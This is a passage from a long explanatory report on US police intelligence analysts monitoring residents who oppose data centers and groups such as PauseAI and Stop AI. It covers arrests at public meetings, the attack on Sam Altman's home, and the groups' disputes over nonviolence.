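Lubrano accepts that the threat is real but rejects using it against critics, so his proposals are a fair test of whether police could respond to it more narrowly. He wants scholars and officials to count attacks properly. He wants operators to toughen infrastructure and add backups so that one failure doesn't spread, and to see executives and researchers better protected, based on a careful assessment of each threat. He also wants governments to break up terrorist networks while engaging with people who worry about jobs, the environment, loss of control or the existential risks of AI. Groups that call for transparency and regulation, he writes, should not be "mistaken for or treated as anti-technology extremists". He judges that most opposition to data centers has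 been nonviolent and concerns their costs. Abrams largely agrees. She calls a purely national-security approach wrong and recommends "a narrow focus on indicators of violent intent", together with a political response to the public's concerns.

Their approach would have kept much of what the analysts collected, including a podcast guest's talk of killing executives and a post promising violence if officials keep voting for data centers. It would have excluded the complaints about utility bills, the boycott calls and the budget committee meetings.

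Most of Lubrano's measures don't involve reading anyone's posts, and the federal government has been cutting back some of them. DHS's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency sends advisers to critical facilities to look for physical weak points. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate 200 of those adviser positions, according to the Senate staff.

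## What does the monitoring mean for residents who oppose a local data center?

More groups oppose data centers than the most often quoted figure suggests. WIRED cited hundreds of groups in 42 states, a count from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* that describes the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the total at that date as 396. Three months later, Data Center Watch (2026) counted 833 active groups in 49 states. These counts don't include how many people belong to each group.

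Some of the groups are older than the AI boom. In 2014 Elena Schlossberg organized her neighbors in Prince William County, Virginia, against a high-voltage line to an Amazon data center. The line would have run through their neighborhood, and the power company's customers would have paid for it. The Progressive's *Resisting the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes four years of town halls, petitions, yard signs and letters to the editor, after which the power company agreed to bury the line along a highway. Schlossberg's group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, now opposes the data centers themselves. The county had 44 in operation and 15 under construction in August 2025. The coalition's leaders advise newcomers to learn the facts about water use and noise first, and anyone who wants evidence of noise has to go near a data center to collect it.

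Most of the objections are practical. Residents complain about water, farmland, noise, light, tax breaks, and the small number of permanent jobs. Many also resent the secrecy, since local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements with developers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, objected that the cost of new infrastructure goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility". *You hate data centers* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer column, describes a woman in a small Georgia town who told a focus group that about 40 people there were being pushed out of their homes. WTOP's *Drawing a line in the sand against more data centers* (2026) reports that in June about 120 people came to a hotel in Manassas, Virginia, where three state senators had invited them to speak. Many were angry at politicians who wanted to renew the industry's tax breaks. *The data center backlash is reshaping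 American politics* (Neuman, 2026) found that the dispute cuts across party lines and has produced unexpected alliances.

### The ordinary acts on the analysts' lists

Several things that such residents routinely do appear in the 2026 documents:

| What a resident might do | Whose document | How the analysts treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or watch a site | Northern Virginia center | Suspicious activity |
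| Call online for a boycott or protest | Philadelphia center | Indicator of increased threat |
| Criticize higher utility bills | Philadelphia center | Indicator of increased threat, if "extensive" |
| Join "disruptive First Amendment activity" | Philadelphia center | Indicator of increased threat |
| Complain at a town hall or budget meeting | Several centers, unnamed | Tracked or recorded |

The Philadelphia analysts' indicators were meant to gauge the amount of opposition around the city, unlike a suspicious activity report, which describes one person's behavior. So even by the analysts' own criteria, one person who complains about an electric bill is not a suspect.

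The photography entry is more personal, and its context makes it worse. The Northern Virginia analysts were warning about "anti-government, anti-authority violent extremists" who might target data centers, according to The New American, so an officer who reads "photography" there will think first of reconnaissance.

The published passages don't define "disruptive", the vaguest word on the lists. It could mean blocking a road or booing a planning commissioner. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that residents' worries about data centers are "legitimate, popular political concerns". He said the analysts had grouped protected activity with "the most extreme, possible scenarios", referring to their mention of nuclear material. He also thought police might now scrutinize ordinary complaints more closely.

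### Which centers followed the meetings?

The published accounts don't identify the fusion centers that tracked public meetings. Gizmodo attributes the tracking of town halls and budget committees only to "several fusion centers." *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, a retelling of WIRED's article by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, gives budget meetings in Arlington or Fairfax County as examples of events that analysts documented because residents had used them to oppose data centers.

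Both counties are in Northern Virginia, so the regional center there is the obvious candidate. That is only an inference from geography, and the source for the two counties is weak. The Fairfax County Police Department runs the center jointly with the Virginia State Police and 20 local, state and federal agencies, according to its *NVRIC Achieves Intelligence Excellence; Named Fusion Center of the Year* (2024). If the inference is right, a Fairfax resident who asked the county board to change its budget could have ended up in a report from an office that the county helps run.

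Anyone can attend a budget meeting, and counties commonly record them, so an analyst's summary of one reveals nothing secret. But the summary changes who reads about the speaker and why. The police analyst records an objection because it might relate to a threat, not so that the board can consider it, as a clerk would.

### One resident and three acts

Suppose a resident of Prince William County wants to stop a data center near her house. No published passage describes one person doing everything in this example, but police analysts somewhere have listed or recorded each activity in it.

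Suppose a resident who opposes a data center parks on a public road and photographs the construction fence for a slide she plans to show the planning commission. A guard who sees her can send an anonymous tip, with a picture of her, through the state fusion center's web form. He doesn't know about the slide, so the tip won't mention it. The Northern Virginia center's list includes both "photography" and "observation/surveillance", so an analyst already has a category for what she did. If the analyst writes it up, it becomes a suspicious activity report, which a range of local governments and agencies could read. According to the Fairfax County Police Department, the center's participants include Prince William County, the Washington airports authority and small towns such as Occoquan and Haymarket, and several federal, state and local agencies keep staff on site.

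That evening she shares the Facebook meme about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" data centers because she thinks it's funny. The Philadelphia bulletin includes the same meme, along with the analysts' note about the comments under it. A stranger's reply could therefore make her post look much more serious than she intended.

Her post could also be shared more widely than the report about her photographs. The Philadelphia center sent its bulletin through the national fusion center network to state, local and federal police. An officer in another state would see the meme with little idea of who posted it or how her friends took it. The analysts may not have known much more, since The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the people behind the posts about sabotage and burning as unidentified and only "purportedly" from the Philadelphia area. Anonymity gives the resident some protection, but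 an officer who wanted her name could start by looking at the account.

At Tuesday's hearing, she tells the commission that the project will raise her electric bill, and she asks her neighbors to boycott the company behind it. An analyst following the meeting could note both remarks in a report on local opposition. Under the Philadelphia approach, the analyst would treat them as small additions to a regional trend and would not need to name her. Police elsewhere might read, accurately, that residents of Prince William County were angry about bills and were calling for a boycott.

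If a resident photographs a data center from a public road, shares a joke online and speaks in turn at a hearing, police could have three separate records of her by the end of the week, written by different people for different purposes. None of these acts is a crime, so she faces no charge. There is also no proof that anyone has opened a file on her. The published passages don't show an analyst connecting one resident's photographs, posts and remarks at a hearing, and legal standards limit what police may collect and keep about people they don't suspect of a crime.

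The worst outcome for her would come if someone later combined the records. If a vandal cut the fence the following month, an investigator could search for people who had shown an interest in the site and find her. The meme might lead him to see her photographs as reconnaissance, and the photographs might make the meme look like a statement of intent. Each would seem to confirm the other, though neither was good evidence on its own. Spencer Reynolds's complaint about officers who see what they want to see would apply here.

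Someone would have cut the fence, so it would be reasonable for the investigator to talk to people who had photographed it. A short conversation might clear her. No outlet has reported a case like this among data center opponents, so the danger remains hypothetical. Reynolds nevertheless predicted "more surveillance and criminalization" of people who oppose the industry, in remarks that Android Authority repeats.

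### Residents whom police removed or arrested

Much more is known about what police have done to opponents in person. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026) counts at least 37 people arrested while protesting against data centers in 2026, as of about early August. Most were peaceful and had broken only petty rules. Police intervened in 12 other confrontations between protesters and politicians. Thirty-seven arrests is few given that more than 800 groups are going to meetings across the country, although the tally can miss arrests that no reporter noticed.

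The best-known case is the arrest of Darren Blanchard, a farmer in Claremore, Oklahoma. On 17 February 2026 he spoke against Project Mustang, Beale Infrastructure's planned data center there, and exceeded his three-minute limit. He argued that interruptions from the audience had cost him several seconds, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center opponent draws support after arrest for “speaking too long”* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma farmer arrested and jailed for trespassing* (2026) reports that the arresting officer wrote that Blanchard ignored an instruction to leave, walked to the front and "insisted on giving them paperwork". Police handcuffed him and took him to the county jail. He pleaded not guilty to trespassing, which carries a $200 penalty. 404 Media's *Bodycam Shows Moment Cops Arrested a Man for Speaking Too Long* includes police footage of the arrest, which Blanchard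 made public.

On 7 May, the plan commission in Hobart, Indiana, required speakers to give their name, address and phone number before commenting on a planned Amazon data center. Pablo Payan refused and kept talking into the microphone, according to the city, so officers led him out. The city also says he refused to leave the building. Fox Chicago could not hear him say this in the video, which shows an officer pushing him over a railing and handcuffing him (*Video shows man removed, arrested at Indiana data center meeting*, 2026). Police arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. Payan called it "a flex of power" and said he planned to take legal action.

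Hobart's lawyer said the rule helps the city keep accurate records and prepare for possible lawsuits, and Indiana allows cities to set reasonable rules for public comment. But a rule like this matters more once residents know that police analysts in other states have followed such meetings. Residents who don't want to appear in a police report must either give their name and address in public or stay silent. Payan didn't give police monitoring as his reason for refusing.

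Officers escorted Angelita Soriano out of a later Hobart meeting after she exceeded her two minutes and, according to the city, started yelling. She was not charged. She complained that a representative of NIPSCO, the electricity company involved in the project, had also gone over two minutes without being stopped. If that's accurate, her objection is stronger than a complaint about the time limit itself, because a limit is fair only if it applies to both sides.

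The arrest in Emporia, Kansas, is the hardest to defend on the known facts. Lux Claridge, a high school teacher, went to a commission meeting on 22 July to speak against a data center planned for 1,000 acres of prairie near Claridge's home. The commission had warned that it might remove people for clapping, snapping their fingers or making rude comments, according to Straight Arrow News' *High school teacher arrested at city meeting after clapping*. When Claridge clapped, police dragged the teacher out, and the city held Claridge for eight hours on charges of disorderly conduct and interfering with an officer. 404 Media's *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting* reports that the city later dropped the case and passed the information to the county.

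Everyone in Emporia lost the chance to speak at city meetings for about a month after one person clapped at one. The city moved its meetings of 5 and 19 August online and allowed no public comment at either, "in the interest of public safety", according to 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026). Residents could still email or phone, and the city planned to bring back public comment on 2 September.

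Accounts differ about the most violent arrest. In October, more than 100 residents packed a planning commission meeting in Provo, Utah, where commissioners voted unanimously to recommend rules allowing data centers in parts of the county. *Utah County Planning Commission meeting disruption ends in protester's arrest* (Thomas, 2026) dates the meeting to 20 October, while *'This Is Assault'* (Common Dreams, 2026) puts it on Wednesday, 21 October. Deputies told Aspen Azalea, a 27-year-old activist, to leave, but she stayed in her seat. A deputy wrote that he felt a blow to the groin when he pulled her out of the row. Azalea denies kicking him.

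KSL's *Residents cited after physical altercation over data center discussion* reports the sheriff's account that two other people grabbed Azalea to stop the deputies from removing her, and that she and the deputy then "went to the ground" in the lobby. According to Common Dreams, video shows the deputy slamming her face-first onto the floor. She said she suffered a concussion, and admitted shouting during the meeting. She faces misdemeanor charges of disrupting a meeting, resisting arrest and assaulting an officer. The alleged blow would be an offense, but it wouldn't settle whether the deputy used too much force afterward.

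The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), an opinion piece by conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz, describes more cases. In April an officer arrested Ismael Arvizu in Imperial County, California, after he applauded another resident's threat to start a recall petition, and prosecutors charged him with threatening a public official. In Midland, Texas, officers removed a man who had calmly raised a point of order, apparently without arresting him. Police in Dixon, Illinois, arrested Harley Delander on felony charges of intimidation and stalking after he organized a protest outside the home of a former state legislator who was promoting a data center. A protest at someone's home is more alarming than a speech at a hearing, but Horowitz writes that police produced no credible evidence of planned violence.

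Police in Wisconsin have also arrested three women, ArcaMax reported. After officers arrested an opponent named Le Jeune at a Common Council meeting in the state, another resident, Dawn Stacey, told the council that "we have people being dragged out of the room", according to Common Dreams.

Officials at these meetings have reason to be nervous, because several have received threats and in April somebody shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, treat the arrests and the threats as part of the same rising tension. A commission also can't get through its agenda if people shout over it. But most of these arrests began over a time limit, a refusal to give a name, or applause, none of which is a sign that anyone is about to be attacked.

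### Did a police bulletin lead to any of the arrests?

No reporter, lawyer or official has linked any of these removals or arrests to an intelligence bulletin. In the cases from meetings, both sides describe a dispute that began at the meeting. None of the named cases occurred in Pennsylvania, Virginia or New York, where the offices that produced most of the main passages are.

Horowitz comes closest to claiming a link. He discusses the arrests alongside the Philadelphia bulletin and argues that the authorities invent a vague threat and then use it "to justify surveillance, intimidation, and arrests". He offers no arrest report, briefing or email connecting the arrests to the bulletin. He makes a similar argument about Carroll County, Maryland, where marshals accompanied surveyors working on transmission lines for data centers. He thinks the marshals were meant to make opponents look dangerous,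 but he cites no evidence about why anyone sent them.

A link between the documents and the arrests is possible. Most of the arrests came before or soon after the public learned about the documents, but police could have read them earlier. The Philadelphia center apparently wrote its bulletin ten weeks before Blanchard's arrest, and the Capitol Police sent their note to departments across the country in April. An officer who had read that data center protests might turn violent could be quicker to grab someone who won't sit down. Showing that this happened would require an arrest report that cites a bulletin, or a record of what officers were told before a meeting. These records can be hard to get. Emporia refused to show 404 Media its report on Claridge's arrest.

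The number of opposition groups doubled in three months, crowds got bigger, and small-town boards used to empty rooms tried to control them with strict rules and a few police officers. This is a simpler explanation for the arrests, and it would hold even if no fusion center had ever written about data centers. For residents deciding whether to go to a hearing, being arrested there is currently a better-documented risk than having an analyst read their Facebook posts.

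### What local opponents said about the documents

Few local opponents have commented by name on the disclosures. The clearest response came from Karen Feridun, an environmental activist in Berks County, Pennsylvania, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance. "The more they try to silence us, the louder we'll get," she told a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist in June. She wasn't surprised by the monitoring, because, she said, police had also spied on her campaign against fracking in the 2010s.

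Pennsylvania has a history of this. The Intercept recounts that Governor Ed Rendell apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office hired a private firm that produced alarming reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking. Feridun may be a poor guide to how other people will react, because she has fought energy companies for more than a decade and already assumed that the police were watching. A retired couple at their first zoning hearing is more likely to be frightened off.

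There has been little comparable comment from the other states with prominent data center fights. Schlossberg's and Sheehan's remarks in Virginia appeared in March, before the disclosures. In Indiana, Payan complained of intimidation, but he was talking about the officers who had arrested him. The woman in the Georgia focus group talked about water and homes. Local officials have also said little publicly, apart from the Philadelphia police's reply.

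Feridun told the columnist that activists saw the monitoring as an attempt to intimidate them, and that it was increasing their fear that the AI in data centers would be used for wider domestic surveillance.

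## What does it mean for groups that protest against AI or warn of its risks?

Karen Feridun's group opposes particular buildings. PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug want to pause or stop the most advanced AI, and many of their members believe it could kill everyone. The passages that reporters quoted from the 2026 documents don't name any of these groups. But the New York police analysts wrote about a belief that many AI risk advocates hold, and treated its spread as a danger.

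### What the groups want and what they allow

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI wants governments to agree on a binding treaty that would halt work on the most powerful systems. It forbids volunteers to do anything illegal, including trespassing or chaining themselves to doors, and it counts property damage as violence.

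PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore in Berkeley, California, is a separate organization that also rejects lawbreaking. Pause advocates use fairly conventional tactics. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of one of their conferences, describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest.

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement about lawbreaking. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance* that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance. In 2022, Reichstadter had spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" over tactics. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. The group is based in San Francisco and wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its members protest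 at the headquarters of AI companies. In November 2025, a member of its legal defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on a theater stage.

Pull the Plug is a British group that started in January 2026 with money from an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Its members favor direct action, and some used to campaign with the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. In the autumn of 2026, activists walked into a London hotel dinner where an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking, unfurled a banner and shouted slogans. The group's actions so far have been disruptive rather than violent, and American fusion centers have little reason to monitor a group in London.

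Most of what these groups do is lawful protest, such as marches, leaflets and meetings with politicians. A hunger strike on a public sidewalk may look alarming, but it is usually lawful too. Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law to make a point, and usually accepting arrest. The activist Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Officers booked Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 after he allegedly defied a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

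People disagree about whether property damage counts as violence. *You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI risk advocates write, reports that Stop AI includes property damage in its definition. The essay supports that choice because arson can hurt people, attacks on buildings can escalate, and a movement that the public sees as violent won't save its reputation by arguing about words. It would not count graffiti as violence.

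A protester who blocks a door and waits for the police is breaking the law, but isn't a domestic violent extremist under the FBI and DHS definition, which requires unlawful violence. The Philadelphia analysts blur this distinction with the phrase "disruptive First Amendment activity," which they don't define. An officer reading it couldn't tell whether it covers PauseAI despite the group's rule about obeying the law.

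### "Paranoid views regarding AI"

The New York analysts came closest to discussing these groups in a passage about the Zizians, the followers of Ziz LaSota. LaSota was an extreme member of the rationalists, a loose community that tries to improve human reasoning and has long worried about advanced AI. Prosecutors have charged three of the Zizians with murder. WIRED's article on the documents, *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, quotes the analysts' prediction that "paranoid views regarding AI" may proliferate after the trial.

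The analysts expected this because of two beliefs that the Zizians had tried to justify: that "a godlike incarnation of AI is imminent", and that people should devote themselves now to "ensuring its compliance with human morality, or face existential consequences".

Apart from the word "godlike", that is a fair summary of why the field of AI alignment exists. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and many do so because they think very powerful AI is coming and could be disastrous if it has the wrong aims. WIRED likewise noted that a milder version of the Zizians' fears is common among alignment experts, machine-learning engineers and even leading AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that PauseAI's *Respectful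 dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* quotes. The concern is mainstream enough that Anthropic told investors later in 2026 that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity".

To explain the danger, the analysts cited beliefs that the Zizians share with thousands of peaceful people. If the allegations are true, something other than those shared beliefs made this small group different. The analysts may have meant only the Zizians' more extreme version of the beliefs, however, and WIRED quotes only parts of their report.

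### Belief and conduct as warning signs

Fear of an apocalypse, like opposition to data centers, is a poor warning sign because far too many harmless people share it. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, which would be around 100 million adults. Most of them were presumably thinking of religion or war rather than AI. But even if only one in a thousand of them feared AI, police would have 100,000 people to consider, while there are only a handful of known cases of violence or serious threats by people who feared an AI catastrophe.

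Kirchner's case offers an example of a better warning sign. In November 2025, according to Stop AI, he assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* adds that this member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, and that Kirchner had allegedly made statements "renouncing nonviolence". Later on the day of the assault, he met other members, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. On the morning of 21 November, they found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him.

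Stop AI then warned the security teams of the major American AI companies and published a statement. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* and Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduce parts of it. The group wrote that it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon, but feared he might be a danger to himself or others. *You can't trust violence* was written by someone who also phoned AI companies about him. OpenAI told employees to shelter in place that day, after callers told the police he had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people". He was still missing in April 2026, and nobody is known to have been hurt at any company.

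Stop AI's members worried about Kirchner because of the assault and the talk of giving up nonviolence. His fear of AI couldn't have set him apart, since presumably everyone in the group shared it. The people who first noticed the warning signs shared his beliefs, and police would lose a good source of warnings if such people came to think that calling the authorities would put them under suspicion too.

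Urgent language is nearly as ambiguous as belief. Goldman quotes a December 2025 post linked to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The post sounds ominous in hindsight, but Fournes, the former AI engineer who is now PauseAI's chief executive, used similar language later in 2026. He wrote, "We need to act over a matter of days, not weeks or months," when asking people to contact journalists and politicians, join protests and speak out. An analyst who had only these two sentences could not have told which writer would later face attempted murder charges.

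### What an analyst could say in reply

The New York analysts could defend themselves by arguing that someone who believes a few executives are about to cause human extinction might come to see killing one of them as self-defense. Abrams writes that people who expect an apocalypse can become more tolerant of risk and more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Her example is Ted Kaczynski, who justified his bombings as necessary to prevent a disaster caused by technology.

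Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, applies this argument to the protest groups. She told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can turn radical after hearing apocalyptic rhetoric, even if no one calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt said that Elmore never advocates violence but raises "the stakes about doom". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, likewise said after the attack that some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences, Duffy reported for CNN in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

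The analysts could add that they were writing a five-year forecast and did not accuse any individual. They could also argue that officers need to understand a belief to understand threats based on it. A detective who had never heard of the fear that AI could cause human extinction might not see why a young man from Texas would carry a list of AI executives, or know whom else he might want to attack.

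These are good reasons for police to know about the belief, but not to suspect someone for holding it. *You can't trust violence* responds to the taunt that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. It argues that bombing would fail because it would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and turn AI into a security matter with less public oversight and less cooperation between countries. On this view, fear of extinction leads to violence only in someone who also thinks violence would work.

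The author relies on research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns generally succeed more often than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan studied movements for independence or a change of regime, and the author admits that their results may not apply to a dispute about one technology. An essay about strategy may also mean little to an attacker who is not thinking rationally, and Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was in an acute mental health crisis.

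Lubrano, who also spoke to Goldman, thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI and Stop AI. Neither he nor Weiss-Blatt offered data on whether joining one makes a person more or less likely to attack somebody. Without such data, police can better justify starting from a threat, an assault or an attempt to get a weapon, and using the person's beliefs to interpret it.

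### How the groups answered after the attack on Altman

PauseAI and Stop AI each had some online contact with Moreno-Gama and disclosed it within days of the April attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the fuller of the two accounts, he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group says none contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in PauseAI, attended no events and took part in no campaigns.

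After the attack, PauseAI banned the suspect from its Discord server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. If the deletion had gone through, routine moderation would have looked very much like destroying evidence. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

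Stop AI said he had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After someone gave him a firm yes, he stopped posting. Stop AI also announced that it had removed both of its founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025 after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence". Valerie Sizemore, one of five people who now lead the group, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing would "give people something other than violence to do".

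PauseAI made the same argument at greater length. Without organized, peaceful movements, it wrote, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, and the groups' dealings with Moreno-Gama partly support it, since moderators on both forums pushed back when he tested the limits. He allegedly went ahead anyway. On Stop AI's forum, the main effect of the rule was that he went quiet. It is hard to say what a volunteer moderator should have done instead, because asking about a forum's rules is not a threat.

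Other organizations also condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. Elmore had been on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She said people had "really smeared" PauseAI US with a connection to the attack, and that the Discord server was separate from the channels her organization uses.

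The groups announced few new rules. Fournes told Duffy that PauseAI would "double down on what we've always done — peaceful, lawful advocacy", and Elmore said her organization already vetted its volunteers. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* lets the group respond to bad behavior with anything from an informal chat to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. But the protocol is undated, and much of it deals with harassment and protecting minors, so it is weak evidence that PauseAI was responding to the attack.

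PauseAI did try to sound more hopeful. In *Respectful dialogue*, published after the attack, it insists that its members "are not so-called doomers" and that a pause is "entirely achievable". That is a sensible answer to Weiss-Blatt if despair, rather than fear, makes people dangerous. But PauseAI has an obvious interest in believing that, and the claim would be difficult to test.

### Little response to the documents themselves

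All of these statements about the attack were made before the documents leaked or dealt with a different subject. PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute were answering questions about a suspect, not responding to the police analysts' reports, which the public had not yet seen.

None of the three protest groups is known to have responded publicly to the disclosures of May and June, though a short post on a forum or chat server could easily have been missed. Fournes wrote a good deal online up to September 2026 about PauseAI's money, its strategy and a surge of public interest in AI safety, but not about police monitoring. The closest thing to a comment is *You can't trust violence*, which warned in April, before the disclosures, that violence could give governments a pretext for crackdowns.

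The groups may have had several reasons not to reply. Most of the published passages concern data centers, and a group that isn't named may see no need to respond. Replying would also put its name beside the word "extremism" in more headlines, and some commentators had already called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" that spring. The groups may also have been busy.

In April PauseAI invited journalists, investigators and members of the public to get in touch, writing that it welcomed scrutiny of its methods and had "nothing to hide". We can't tell from this whether it would mind an analyst reading its server for months without asking.

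### Open forums, private chats and blocked doors

An open forum helps a group show that it is peaceful, but it also makes the group easy for the police to watch. PauseAI could give an exact count of Moreno-Gama's messages because he had posted them on a server that it controlled. Anyone can join that server, so news reports can present one stranger's posts as evidence about the whole movement. The Philadelphia analysts read public posts about data centers, and an analyst who wanted to read PauseAI's messages in the same way would only have to sign up.

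Moving to private channels would solve some of these problems but create others. Moderators who want to bring in new volunteers need a place where strangers can ask questions, and a group that suddenly closes its forum may look as if it has something to hide. Private channels are also less secure than activists may hope, because encryption gives little protection if someone in a chat passes the messages on. In 2025, the New York police worked with the FBI to monitor a chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where activists were organizing volunteers to observe immigration court hearings. WIRED mentions the case, which The Guardian first reported from documents it had obtained. The FBI treated the chat as part of a wider investigation into "anarchist violent extremist actors".

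Disruptive tactics attract police attention simply because some of them are illegal. Police would take an interest in people who plan to block OpenAI's front door whether or not they considered them extremists. Activists who choose civil disobedience generally know and accept this. The danger for them is that analysts may stop distinguishing a planned trespass from a planned attack, especially when a former leader of the group allegedly threatened to murder people.

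PauseAI tries to avoid all this by keeping its distance from people who break the law. It takes no joint actions with them, it disavowed Kirchner, and Fournes has called disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray the movement as criminal. This has probably helped with politicians, but people still linked PauseAI to the attack on Altman. Members who want to do more than hold signs also have to leave, and they may end up in smaller groups with fewer people to restrain them, a risk that PauseAI's leaders rarely discuss. Kirchner went from PauseAI to Stop AI, though Stop AI also had a policy of nonviolence. Most people who leave for such groups never threaten anyone.

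Some scholars think radicals can help a movement's moderates. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for a movement to produce a radical flank, and that radical outbursts can make its moderates more credible. He said the AI movement as a whole "is gaining visibility and leverage". He was talking about public attention and pressure on companies. But a single attack in a movement's name also gives police analysts a reason to read the moderates' posts, so moderates might gain influence and still come under more surveillance.

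### The quarrel over nonviolence

PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out publicly in 2026, partly over what nonviolence requires. By the summer, da Rui and Fournes had described PauseAI US in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* as a distinct organization with "a different leadership team and approach". PauseAI then withdrew its endorsement in a LessWrong post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, which was online by the start of September.

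Nobody in the dispute proposed hurting anyone. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character. "We do not make humans the problem," it wrote. "The problem is their actions." It said such attacks were incompatible with its "fundamental commitment to nonviolence" and that the movement wouldn't win by vilifying people it wants "to bring to the table". Elmore had publicly condemned people who work at AI companies in much harsher terms. One commenter summarized her case as saying that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step toward changing someone's mind.

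Many readers of the post disliked PauseAI's reasoning, including some who approved of the split. One called it "absurd" to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge each other's character to cooperate. Another wrote that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, which they considered an indirect call for violence by the state. Others replied that asking for criminal trials is not a call for violence. One commenter suspected that PauseAI was mainly worried about donors, and claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk, had refused to support anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke by a fictional character.

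PauseAI's wide definition of nonviolence, which rules out insults, is risky for a group that police might be reading about. Critics of the 2026 documents argue that harsh words about an industry are protected speech and far from an attack. If activists describe harsh words as a breach of nonviolence, an analyst could quote them to argue the opposite. PauseAI may be right that insults are bad tactics, and its leaders plainly want a friendlier movement, but it could enforce the same standard as a rule about respect.

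Activists still disagree about how far they should go. Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025 lasted 30 days and inspired another outside Google DeepMind in London. According to Morgan, the strikes got plenty of press coverage but no response from either company. On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a new hunger strike at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, used Callender's strike to ask why people who warn of an apocalypse are so reluctant to take drastic measures. The New York analysts worried that the same belief could lead people to take such measures. So far, most people who hold it have kept writing to politicians and standing on sidewalks with signs.

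## What part do companies and policy groups play in watching activists?

Some of the material in the 2026 documents came from SITE Intelligence, Rita Katz's firm, rather than from police analysts. This included the alert about the "neo-Luddite" Discord server and the nonviolent video about a Meta data center in Georgia. More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news outlet that covers workers and corporate power, made the video, according to *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*.

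An officer who receives such a video from a counterterrorism firm may well see something more sinister than unhappy neighbors. Firms like SITE also have a commercial reason to send too much, since a customer who hears nothing for months may doubt they need the subscription.

### A market for reports on critics

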